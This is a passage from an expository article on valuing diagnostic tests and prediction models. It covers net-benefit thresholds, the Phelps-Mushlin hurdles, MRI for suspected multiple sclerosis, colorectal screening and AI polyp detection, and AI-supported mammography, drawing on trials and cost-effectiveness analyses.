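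The difficulty grows when researchers average net benefit over many thresholds to get a single score. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine a population in two equal halves, one with a threshold of 10% and the other with 11%. The decision hardly matters for the first half but is a matter of life and death for the second. An average gives both halves equal weight, because net benefit sets the benefit of every true positive to one. Reading the curve at one threshold at a time avoids the problem. As an alternative, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose weighting each threshold by how much is at stake, which requires estimating the stakes as well as the threshold.

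Older measures contain such weights implicitly. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, amounts to a weighted average over all thresholds, with most weight around 50%. Most clinical thresholds are much closer to 0% or 100%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes averaging only over the thresholds that matter for the decision, such as 5% to 20%.

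A third objection is that net benefit counts every correctly flagged patient as a gain, whether or not treatment helps. Vickers and colleagues reply in the guide that the threshold already reflects the effect of treatment. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, it is worth taking only above a 10% risk of heart attack. If it prevents a fifth of them, the threshold falls to 5%. The reply is correct, but it means that whoever sets the threshold has to estimate the treatment's effect correctly. A doctor who believes the drug works twice as well as it does will set the threshold at half what it should be, which will make the net benefit wrong too.

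The choice of outcome matters just as much. Of the 867 cancers in the study by Nam and colleagues, 464 had a Gleason score below 7, and the guide treats finding low-grade cancers as overdiagnosis. At a 10% threshold, biopsying all the men is worth 341 units per 1,000 men if every cancer found counts as a benefit, but only 99 if just the aggressive ones count.

Net benefit also assumes that users always act on the chosen threshold. In 2016, Vickers and colleagues suggested adding impact studies, which measure how a model changes decisions in practice and how those changes affect patients.

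## MRI for suspected multiple sclerosis: valuing a diagnostic test before adopting it

A scanner costs much more to buy and run than a risk calculator, so it helps to know beforehand whether its scans could be worth the money. McNeil and Adelstein (1976) argued that researchers should work out the value of new diagnostic procedures, in health and in money, before doctors use them widely. In *Focusing Technology Assessment Using Medical Decision Theory*, Phelps and Mushlin (1988) proposed a way to do this mostly from published data. They and their colleagues later studied MRI for people with suspected multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerves in the brain and spinal cord.

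### Two hurdles

Phelps and Mushlin first identify the fallback action for one kind of patient, calculate the value of information as in the first section, and compare it with the cost of a test. They then add up the gains across all eligible patients to see whether the total justifies introducing the technology.

Nobody knows the accuracy of a new device at the start, so researchers do the calculation twice. The first calculation, Hurdle I, assumes that the device is never wrong. No real test can be worth more than a perfect one, so if the device isn't worth its cost even on this assumption, a health service can drop it without paying for an accuracy study. If it passes, researchers measure its actual accuracy and use that in the second calculation, Hurdle II.

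Neither hurdle normally requires a randomised trial. Hurdle I uses existing figures on how common the disease is and how well treatment works. For Hurdle II, if the new test is harmless, researchers can give every patient both the new test and the best existing one and compare the results.

Claxton (1996), in *The Value of Clinical Information*, works through an invented example. Treating a sick patient adds 4 units of health and costs £12,000. Treating a healthy patient takes away 2 units and costs £8,000. If the health service is willing to pay £4,000 for a unit of health, then

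- the benefit of treating a sick patient is b = 4 × 4,000 − 12,000 = £4,000
- the harm of treating a healthy patient is l = 2 × 4,000 + 8,000 = £16,000
- the treatment threshold is 16,000 / (16,000 + 4,000) = 80%

For a patient at the threshold, where any test is most valuable, a perfect test is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = £3,200. The test in the example, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 16,000 = £2,240, so whether it is worth adopting depends on its price.

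| Price of a test | Hurdle I (limit £3,200) | Hurdle II (limit £2,240) | Pre-test probabilities at which to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,500 | fails | not needed | none |
| £2,500 | passes | fails | none |
| £1,500 | passes | passes | 69% to 86% |

To justify a price of £2,500, a test's sensitivity and specificity must add up to at least 178%, based on the figures from Hurdle I. This test's add up to 170%. Phelps and Mushlin call the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that would justify a test's cost its challenge region. A device with no prospect of reaching that region is not worth studying further.

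Applying Hurdle I can make the accuracy study smaller. At £1,500, even a perfect test would be worth using only at pre-test probabilities between about 38% and 91%. For a patient at the bottom of that range, lowering the cut-off is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false positives adds six to seven points of sensitivity. At the top, 0.4 of a point is enough. Researchers can ignore the parts of the receiver operating characteristic curve that are steeper than the first ratio or flatter than the second, because no doctor should use a cut-off there.

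A test that is worth its price for some patients may still not be worth adopting once fixed costs are included. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year, of whom 500 have a pre-test probability of 30%, 300 have 70% and 200 have 80%. At £1,500 a test, the net gain is £60 for each patient at 70% and £740 for each patient at 80%, or £166,000 a year in total. A perfect test would gain £730,000. If the equipment has fixed costs of £300,000 a year, it therefore passes Hurdle I but fails Hurdle II. If doctors also tested the 500 patients at 30%, they would spend another £750,000 on results that should not change anyone's treatment.

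All these figures depend on how much the health service will pay for a unit of health. At £20,000 a unit, the treatment threshold falls to 41% and a perfect test is worth up to about £28,100. Below £3,000 a unit, treatment costs more than it is worth even for a patient who has the disease, so no test has any value.

### What MRI added for people with suspected MS

Early symptoms of MS, such as numbness or blurred vision, have many other possible causes. MRI can show the lesions, or patches of damage, that MS leaves in the brain. In 1990, Mushlin, Phelps and Cathleen Mooney published an analysis of MRI for suspected MS. An accuracy study of the kind Hurdle II requires came later.

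*The Accuracy of Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Patients with Suspected Multiple Sclerosis* (Mushlin and colleagues, 1993) compared MRI with computed tomography (CT), an older X-ray technique, in 303 patients who had both scans. Two people read each image without knowing the patient's history. At least six months later, a panel of neurologists decided who had MS without using the scans, so that neither test was judged against a diagnosis it had influenced. MRI had an AUROC of 0.82, while CT had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance.

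A reading of "definite MS" on MRI was 25 times as common in patients with the disease as in the others, enough to raise the probability of MS from 30% before the scan to 91% after it. A negative scan was much less informative. Of the patients with MS, 25% had a negative scan and 40% had an equivocal one, so doctors could not use MRI to rule the disease out.

MRI also changed what doctors believed. Giang and colleagues (1994), in *Clinical Diagnosis of Multiple Sclerosis*, asked clinicians to diagnose 62 patients before the scan, after it, and after further tests such as spinal fluid analysis. MRI led them to diagnose MS or rule it out in 44% of cases, and the further tests did not change those conclusions. After all the tests, about half of the patients still had only a tentative diagnosis.

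But for most of these patients, an earlier diagnosis would hardly have changed treatment. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Patients with Equivocal Neurological Symptoms*, Mushlin, Mooney and colleagues (1997) estimated how scanning would affect the long-term survival of young adults with unclear symptoms, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. When the chance of an underlying neurological disease was 30%, MRI cost $101,670 for each additional QALY, compared with $20,290 for CT. At higher probabilities, MRI's figure fell to $30,000. They concluded that for most people with such symptoms, CT was cost-effective and MRI was not.

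This result is surprising given the accuracy study, where CT was almost useless. The explanation is probably that CT can also show brain tumours and other conditions in which prompt treatment saves lives. MRI was far better at detecting MS, but detecting MS did little to improve survival.

### The same scan with better treatments

The first successful trial of interferon beta-1b, a drug that reduces relapses, was published in 1993. Researchers then tested whether similar drugs would help people who had had only one attack. *Efficacy and safety of subcutaneous interferon-β-1a* describes the first trial of interferon beta-1a injected under the skin in these patients. In this trial, the Early Treatment in Multiple Sclerosis study, patients received weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for two years. Within those two years, 34% of the interferon group and 45% of the placebo group developed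 clinically definite MS. The proportion reached 30% after 569 days in the interferon group and 252 days in the placebo group. Patients could join only if an MRI scan suggested MS, so scan results now affected who got the drug.

Timing matters because the drugs cannot reverse existing damage, as *Illuminating an Invisible Epidemic* explains. *Early vs. late treatment initiation in multiple sclerosis* (Karampampa, Gyllensten and colleagues, 2022) notes that early treatment has been associated with slower progression of disability. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people who start treatment early may differ in other ways from those who start late.

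This example shows how a better treatment changes the value of a scan. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients have MS, and that the scan flags 58% of those 300, the sensitivity in the 1993 study, and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. It then flags 174 patients correctly and 35 wrongly. The harm of treating someone without MS is fixed at 1 unit, and only the benefit of early treatment changes.

| Benefit of early treatment | Treatment threshold | Fallback action | Value of the scan |
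|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | treat nobody | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | treat nobody | 174 − 35 = 139 |
| 2 | 33% | treat nobody | 348 − 35 = 313 |
| 3 | 25% | treat everybody | 665 − 378 = 287 |
| 6 | 14% | treat everybody | 0 |

The scan is equally accurate in every row, but it has no value if treatment doesn't work. It becomes valuable once treatment is good enough to justify treating patients with a positive scan. Its value falls again as treatment improves further, because patients with a negative scan still have a 16% chance of MS. Once early treatment is good enough, doctors should treat them too, and only a more sensitive scan would be worth having.

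Better drugs did raise the value of early diagnosis, but their price is one limit on how much. The review *Cost-Effectiveness of Multiple Sclerosis Disease-Modifying Therapies* includes a 2009 analysis of American Medicare patients in which the drugs cost between $60,000 and $312,000 per QALY compared with supportive care. A health service that would not pay that much should put no value on a scan whose only use is to start those drugs. The same is true in Claxton's example when a unit of health is worth less than £3,000.

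False positives also became more harmful, since a wrong diagnosis could now mean years of unnecessary injections. Whiting and colleagues (2006) reviewed 29 accuracy studies in *Accuracy of magnetic resonance imaging for the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis*. According to Relias Media's summary, *Does an MRI Diagnose Multiple Sclerosis?*, they concluded that weak methods had inflated the accuracy estimates, and that confirming MS by MRI after a single attack might lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. Misdiagnosis was still a problem in 2019, when *Assessment of lesions on magnetic resonance imaging in multiple sclerosis* attributed part of it to doctors who misread scans or misapplied the diagnostic criteria.

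*Canadian Expert Panel Recommendations for MRI Use in MS Diagnosis and Monitoring* reports that a 2010 revision of those criteria allowed earlier diagnosis in 30% to 50% of patients with a typical first attack and a single contrast-enhanced scan. The panel added that earlier diagnosis doesn't necessarily lead to earlier treatment, which also depends on how certain the diagnosis is and what the patient wants.

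### When current practice is the wrong fallback

Phelps and Mushlin take their figures for treatment from current practice. Claxton objects that this works only if doctors already do what the health service would consider best without the test. To show the problem when they don't, he adds a milder treatment to his example. It gives a sick patient 2 units of health, reduces a healthy patient's health by 1 unit, and costs £2,400 either way. At £4,000 a unit, its net value is £5,600 for a sick patient and −£6,400 for a healthy one. It is therefore better than the original treatment for both, and worth giving when the probability of disease is above 53%.

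Now suppose that doctors pay less attention to the budget and act as if a unit of health were worth £20,000. They will then give the stronger treatment to anyone with a probability of disease above 46%. For a patient at 50%, the health service would value the options as follows:

- stronger treatment, as in current practice: 0.5 × 4,000 − 0.5 × 16,000 = −£6,000
- no treatment, the best choice without a test: £0
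- a perfect test, then the milder treatment if positive: 0.5 × 5,600 = £2,800

The test appears to be worth £8,800 compared with current practice, but it is worth £2,800 compared with the best choice available without it. The other £6,000 comes from no longer giving the stronger treatment to everyone, which doctors could do without the test. In Claxton's calculations, a test priced between about £3,000 and £9,300 would wrongly pass Hurdle I. At Hurdle II, where the mistake could lead a health service to adopt the test, the range is about £2,000 to £8,400.

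A health service can also make the opposite mistake and reject a test it should adopt. If doctors act as if a unit were worth £5,000, they will give the stronger treatment when a perfect test is positive. For a patient at 40%, the test then appears to be worth £1,600. It would be worth £2,240 if they gave the milder treatment instead, so rejecting it at a price of £2,000 would be wrong.

The method may also lack data. In this example, doctors who ignored cost altogether would never use the milder treatment, so researchers could not learn its effects by observing those doctors. They would need a randomised trial of the test and the treatments together, which the method was meant to avoid. Claxton concludes that the method is likely to fail when there are several possible treatments, and then asks when such a trial would be worth its cost.

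His objection is correct, but the logic of Hurdle I still holds. The calculation has to include every treatment that doctors could reasonably use, and a health service should repeat it when a new one arrives. In MS, for example, observing neurologists in 1990 could not have revealed the benefit of drugs they did not yet have. A practical reply to Claxton is that doctors might give up the stronger treatment only after a negative result, and continue it after a positive one. For a patient at 50%, a perfect test would then raise the value of care from −£6,000 to 0.5 × £4,000 = £2,000. Its realised value would be £8,000, though a guideline might achieve most of that for much less.

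The method also assumes that the test only sorts patients into those to treat and those not to treat. Claxton points out that this assumption fails if the test provides information about prognosis, or if its errors are related to those of tests already in use. His version of the example also leaves out any value patients get from being tested.

### Patients who want to know

Many patients want to know what is wrong with them even if nothing can be done about it. Asch, Patton and Hershey (1990), in *Knowing for the Sake of Knowing*, add this wish to the threshold calculation. They measure prognostic information by how far a test can be expected to move the probability of disease from its starting point. For a test with two results, counting movements in both directions, the average movement is

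2·p·(1−p)·(Se + Sp − 1)

This is largest at a pre-test probability of 50%, wherever the treatment threshold is.

In Claxton's original example, a patient with a 30% probability of multiple sclerosis should not be treated whatever the test result, because a positive result raises the probability only to 66% and the treatment threshold is 80%. The test would still move the probability by an average of 29 percentage points. If the patient values each point at £60, that knowledge is worth about £1,760, more than the test's £1,500 price, so the doctor should do the test and still withhold treatment. Asch and colleagues show that a similar range can exist above the treatment threshold, where the doctor should test but treat whatever the result.

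Some patients would rather not know, and for them a change in the probability of disease has a negative value. For a patient with an 80% probability of multiple sclerosis, the test is worth £2,240 as a guide to treatment. If the patient's distress is valued at £60 for each percentage point of change, the test's value falls to about £900 and the patient is right to refuse it. Asch and colleagues use their model to explain such refusals.

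If a patient's utility depends only on the disease and the treatment, a test that cannot change the decision is worthless. Asch and colleagues let utility depend on the patient's beliefs as well. Knowledge then has value of its own only if the relationship between distress and the probability of disease is curved, as it is for someone who finds a 50% chance harder to live with than either 10% or 90%. If distress rose in proportion to the probability, good and bad news would cancel out, because the probability after a test equals, on average, the probability before it.

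Part of what people call the value of knowing comes from the patient's decisions rather than the doctor's. Someone who learns that they have MS may change their plans for work, children or money. The standard calculation can include these decisions if its list of actions includes the patient's, so only reassurance and distress require the extra term.

Members of the Rochester group surveyed 68 patients with suspected MS before and after the diagnostic work-up to try to measure the value of knowing. Of the 62 who answered the question, 59 said they were better off for having the information. On average, patients would have given up 4.5 days of healthy life to get an earlier diagnosis. That is worth about $600 per patient to a health service that pays $50,000 for a QALY.

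The feelings behind that average were mixed. Patients became less optimistic about their future health. Those who learned that they had MS tended to become less anxious, while those who got no clear diagnosis tended to become more anxious. *Effect of Diagnostic Testing for Multiple Sclerosis on Patient Health Perceptions* (O'Connor and colleagues, 1994) found a more favourable pattern in 172 patients. Anxiety was more likely to fall than to rise even among those with MS, and distress about symptoms fell in every group, including patients whose diagnosis was still uncertain. Neither study compared its patients with similar people who had no work-up, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

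In their 1997 cost-effectiveness analysis, Mushlin and colleagues estimated that MRI cost $101,670 per additional QALY when the likelihood of disease was 30%. When they assumed that a negative result reassured patients, the figure fell below $25,000 at any likelihood of disease. If the costs stayed the same, reassurance must have provided at least three-quarters of the benefit at the 30% likelihood. They concluded that MRI could be reasonable for patients who highly valued the information, even at a 5% chance of disease.

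That assumption is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which inconclusive work-ups tended to make people more anxious, and with the accuracy study, in which a quarter of patients with MS had a negative scan. Reassurance is more plausible when the chance of disease is 5%, because a negative result is then much more likely to be right than it is in a clinic for people with suspected MS.

Measuring these effects is still difficult. *Economic Evaluation of Diagnostic Technology* (Sassi, McKee and Roberts, 1997) listed better ways of eliciting utilities for diagnostic tests as a research priority. In *QALYs and rare diseases*, Australian researchers asked patients and parents about genetic testing. Several groups said they had found the information valuable but showed no relevant change on the standard questionnaires used to calculate QALYs. Yet *Genetic Testing of Movements Disorders* reports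 that people put a high value on such knowledge when asked to choose between hypothetical tests. Either the questionnaires miss a real benefit or people value something other than health, in which case a health service must decide whether to pay for it.

An analyst who includes the value of knowing must avoid counting it twice. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* points out that some of the benefit of reduced uncertainty comes from better treatment choices, which the ordinary calculation already includes. Any comfort the analyst counts should also come from a valid result. *Value of a Genetic Diagnosis* separates the personal utility of a valid test from the "perceived utility" of one without validity. Without a distinction like this, a scanner that reported every patient as healthy could pass both hurdles.

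## Colorectal cancer screening: what extra detection is worth

The patients in the earlier cases had symptoms or a worrying blood test. Screening is for people who feel well, few of whom have the disease. If 5 in 1,000 have it, the 90% test from the first section flags about 22 healthy people for every sick one. Without screening, they would all be left alone, so a false alarm harms someone who had nothing wrong. The harms are also immediate, while the benefits can take years. Colorectal cancer usually begins as a polyp, a small growth on the lining of the bowel, which can take about ten years to become cancer, according to SciTechDaily.

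Screening also leads to overdiagnosis, which means finding disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike a patient with a false positive, an overdiagnosed patient does have the disease, so the result counts as correct in an accuracy study even though treatment can only do harm.

Overdiagnosis raises the treatment threshold. Suppose a share *o* of people with a disease would never suffer from it, and treating them does the same harm, l, as treating a healthy person. The average benefit of treating someone with the disease then falls from b to (1−o)·b − o·l, and the threshold rises from t to t/(1−o). If half of all cases are harmless, a doctor whose threshold was 10% should not treat until the probability of disease reaches 20%.

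### Choosing and combining bowel tests

Böttcher and Felder apply their method to three tests for colorectal cancer. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) detects blood in a stool sample. A stool DNA test checks for both blood and DNA markers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 73.3% | 96.4% | $19 |
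| Stool DNA | 93.3% | 89.8% | $649 |
| Colonoscopy | 88.7% | 79.6% | $1,400 |

Colonoscopy can also perforate the bowel, which occasionally kills the patient. Böttcher and Felder value this risk at about $60 per examination. They assume that treating a cancer adds 1.5 QALYs, worth $100,000 each, and costs $75,000, so the benefit b is $75,000.

Doctors can combine the tests in three ways:

- Treat only if every test is positive, and stop at the first negative result. This reduces false positives but misses more cancers. With FIT and stool DNA, sensitivity is 68% and specificity is 99.6%.
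- Treat if any test is positive, and stop at the first positive result. With the same two tests, sensitivity is 98% and specificity is 87%.
- Treat if most tests are positive. With three tests, the last is necessary only when the first two disagree.

The order of the two stool tests can greatly affect the cost. If 2% of people have cancer and both tests must be positive, testing costs about $51 per person when FIT comes first and $651 when stool DNA comes first.

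In Germany, the rate of colorectal cancer is under 1% before age 65 and rises to about 2% by 80. The next table applies Böttcher and Felder's formulas to 10,000 people, 200 of whom have cancer. The last three columns give the value of each strategy after subtracting testing costs, where one unit is the benefit of treating one cancer.

| Strategy | Cancers found | Healthy people flagged | 3% threshold | 20% threshold | 50% threshold |
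|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT alone | 147 | 353 | 133 | 56 | −209 |
| Stool DNA alone | 187 | 1,000 | 69 | −150 | −900 |
| Colonoscopy alone | 177 | 1,999 | −81 | −519 | −2,019 |
| FIT and stool DNA both positive | 137 | 36 | 129 | 121 | 94 |
| All three positive | 121 | 7 | 111 | 109 | 104 |

Stool DNA testing finds the most cancers but is never the best choice. Giving it to everyone has a downside equal to the benefit of treating 87 cancers, and it finds only 40 more cancers than FIT does. At a 50% threshold, the best strategy is the one that finds the fewest cancers, because it flags only seven healthy people.

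At this prevalence, FIT alone is best for thresholds up to 4% or 5%. Above that, it is better to confirm a positive FIT with a stool DNA test. Böttcher and Felder say that adding colonoscopy as a third test becomes worthwhile at a threshold of 30%, although their formulas and inputs put it nearer 40%. When only 0.5% of people have cancer, the second test becomes worthwhile at about 2% and the third at about 15%, because confirmation is more valuable when most positive results are false. When more than 5% have cancer and the threshold is high enough, the majority rule is best because it finds 95% of cancers, and a test that misses a given share of cancers does more harm when more people have the disease.

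These results depend on the tests making independent errors, which is doubtful because FIT and stool DNA both react to blood. Someone with harmless bleeding could test positive on both. In the extreme case where stool DNA is positive for everyone with a false-positive FIT, using it as a second test would spare no healthy person from treatment. The accuracy figures for colonoscopy also look low for the test doctors use to check the others. One of the two sources for these figures is a study of virtual colonoscopy, which uses a CT scan, so they may describe the scan instead of colonoscopy.

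The analysis also treats colonoscopy only as a way to find cancer. But the doctor can remove polyps during the examination, before they become cancerous, and this prevention is a large part of colonoscopy's value.

### AI that marks polyps

Doctors overlook some polyps during colonoscopy. Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses the live video and marks possible polyps on the screen. The doctor then decides what to remove. The main targets are adenomas, the polyps from which most colorectal cancers develop. Specialists judge a doctor's colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have low detection rates are more likely to develop cancer later.

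*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases. Doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. They also removed almost two extra harmless polyps per ten colonoscopies, and each examination took about half a minute longer.

The gain was much smaller for advanced lesions, which are large or look closer to cancer under a microscope. Colonoscopies found an average of 0.16 advanced lesions each with AI and 0.15 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

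Two reviews break the results down by polyp size. *Artificial intelligence–assisted colonoscopy for adenoma and polyp detection* (Shiha, Oka and colleagues, 2023) pools 12 trials with 11,340 patients. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) covers 13 trials with 4,156 patients, but counts all polyps rather than only adenomas.

| Size | Increase in adenomas found (Shiha and colleagues) | Increase in polyps found, in standard deviations (2026 review) |
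|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 56% | 0.21 |
| 6–9 mm | 24% | 0.02 |
| 10 mm or more | 30% | 0.01 |

The two columns are more consistent than they seem. Large adenomas are uncommon, so a 30% increase adds few of them, and Shiha and colleagues found no significant increase in advanced adenomas. One contributor to the 2026 review works for a company whose AI system the review includes, but leaving that system out hardly changed the results. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) analysed each AI system separately for a British assessment and found that the larger effect on small adenomas was not consistent.

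Doctors in nearly all these trials knew when the AI was on, which may have made them search harder. The gain can disappear in ordinary practice. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients when using AI and 37.7% without it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI with doctors in Taiwan who already found many adenomas. Detection rose significantly only in an exploratory analysis of patients with a positive FIT. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, but they led to more frequent follow-up.

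### From an extra adenoma to a cancer avoided

No trial has followed patients long enough to show whether AI prevents cancer. Hassan, Repici and colleagues therefore simulated ten years of follow-up for Europeans aged 60 to 69 in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (2025). The table combines their results with trial figures from a European position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025).

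| Per 10,000 people having a screening colonoscopy | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenomas found | 6,500 | 8,700 | +2,200 |
| People with at least one adenoma found | 3,700 | 4,500 | +800 |
| Advanced adenomas found | 1,200 | 1,300 | +100 |
| People who need surveillance colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,282 | +637 |
| Colorectal cancers within ten years | 82 | 71 | −11 |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer within ten years | 15 | 13 | −2 |

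For each cancer avoided, doctors find 200 extra adenomas, about nine of them advanced, and 58 more people need surveillance, which means repeat colonoscopies to look for new polyps. For each death avoided, they find 1,100 extra adenomas and about 320 more people need surveillance.

Most of the apparent gain disappears because only about one in 22 of the extra adenomas is advanced. In the simulation, detecting nine more advanced adenomas prevents one cancer, and preventing five or six cancers prevents one death. An 8-percentage-point rise in the adenoma detection rate lowers the ten-year risk of cancer by about 0.1 percentage points.

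All these estimates are uncertain, and the interval for cancers runs from 43 fewer to 21 more per 10,000 people. The simulation also did not follow individual adenomas through the advanced stage. It used trials for the effect of AI on detection rates, and an observational study of doctors for the link between detection rates and later cancer.

That link may not hold for AI. Doctors with high detection rates may also inspect the bowel more carefully and remove polyps more completely, which would protect their patients in ways that marking polyps on a screen cannot. If AI raises the detection rate mainly by finding more tiny adenomas, the estimate of 11 cancers avoided is probably too high. But a tiny adenoma may take more than ten years to become cancer, so the simulation leaves out any later benefit.

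The balance also depends on who has the colonoscopy. Hassan and colleagues separately simulated people who had a colonoscopy after FIT screening. Per 100,000 people, AI prevented 50 cancers and sent 819 more people for surveillance, or about 16 for each cancer prevented instead of 58. More than half of this group needed surveillance anyway, so finding extra adenomas changed their follow-up less often. But this estimate is also compatible with AI preventing no cancers.

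### Three panels and one body of evidence

In 2025, three expert panels drew on the same review of trials and reached three different conclusions:

- Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, advised against routine use. Their international panel, convened with *The BMJ*, included three patients as well as clinicians and methodologists.
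- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) recommended AI for screening and surveillance, after its panel of colonoscopy experts voted 13 to 6 in favour.
- The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* cites very low certainty about the effects on cancer and deaths.

The BMJ and ESGE panels both called their recommendations weak, meaning that reasonable patients could choose differently. They agreed that the benefits were small and uncertain and that more people would need surveillance. The BMJ panel gave more weight to the burden of surveillance, and the ESGE majority to the chance of avoiding cancer.

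In the simulation, using AI during a screening colonoscopy reduces a person's risk of cancer by 0.11 percentage points and raises their chance of needing surveillance by 6.4 points. If we ignore its other effects, AI is worth using for someone who thinks getting cancer is more than 58 times as bad as needing surveillance. Many people might well think so, since surveillance may mean only one or two more colonoscopies. But according to the ESGE panel, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of what patients want from AI in colonoscopy, so both panels had to infer it.

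### The case for using it

AI seems to do little direct harm. In the simulation, complications such as bleeding and perforation did not increase significantly, and AI adds little examination time. In trials where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, the first examination missed 16% of adenomas with AI and 35% without it. The effect on advanced lesions may also be larger than the average per colonoscopy suggests, since Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that the share of patients with at least one advanced lesion rose from 11.5% to 12.7% with AI.

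AI may also help doctors find serrated lesions, a flatter kind of polyp that can become cancer and is easy to miss. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which covers 48 trials, estimates that two of the systems increase the share of patients found to have one by 25% and 36%. Finding these lesions could matter more than finding another tiny adenoma. But Shahnaz Sultan, who worked on both the AGA and BMJ guidelines, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and needs to get better at detecting difficult ones.

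Doctors who miss more polyps have more to gain from AI assistance. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools trials of such doctors. A hospital could get more value by giving AI to them than to experts like those in Taiwan.

The strongest argument, though, is that much of the burden comes from surveillance rules, which guideline panels can change. If people with only one or two tiny adenomas didn't have to come back early, doctors could still remove the adenomas without adding so many colonoscopies. The AGA has called for reassessing follow-up intervals for this reason. Such a change would make the AI more valuable even if its accuracy stayed the same.

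### Mammography, where AI can save time

AI for detecting polyps works alongside the doctor and saves no labour, so its value depends on better detection. In breast screening, AI can be worth using even if it finds no extra cancers, by reducing radiologists' workload. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that these specialists are in short supply.

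The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of this work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each mammogram scored 10.

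*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. That is about 880 fewer readings per 1,000 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive, based on interim results for the first 80,033 women.

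A higher detection rate could mean more overdiagnosis, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse than double reading, but did not show that it was better. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), though the trial did not formally test these differences.

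AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have become harder to treat by then and others might never have caused harm, but these two results don't show how many were in each group. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European position paper treats as a sign of real benefit. That is encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed the woman could have the same features.

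The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5% with specificity staying at 98.5%, does not show that the extra detection was useful either. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so overdiagnosed cancers raise it too. If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

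An improved model may not help with the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version from the trial with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%.

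The time saved is the more certain gain, but its value depends on how radiologists use it. Jessie Gommers, who led the analysis, said in a statement quoted by AJMC that radiologists could do other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. At the confidence interval's upper limit, AI would lead to about three more interval cancers and 8,800 fewer readings per 10,000 women. A programme with too few radiologists to screen everyone on time might still accept that risk, while one with enough staff might prefer to keep the second reader.

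## Two mortality predictors: one left care unchanged, one was followed by fewer deaths

Polyp detectors and mammography software look for something a doctor can remove or treat. Other hospital models predict whether a patient will die soon, from any cause. Such a prediction can be accurate without indicating a treatment, so its value depends heavily on what doctors do with it. Randomised trials in the Netherlands and Taiwan gave doctors these predictions, with very different results.

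### A score that beat doctors' intuition

RISKINDEX is a machine-learning score from Maastricht University Medical Center that estimates an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. It uses the patient's age and sex and the results of at least four routine laboratory tests. At three other hospitals it had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, a 2021 study of emergency patients with sepsis, found that machine learning predicted deaths better than internal medicine physicians did, and presented this as support for introducing machine learning in emergency departments.

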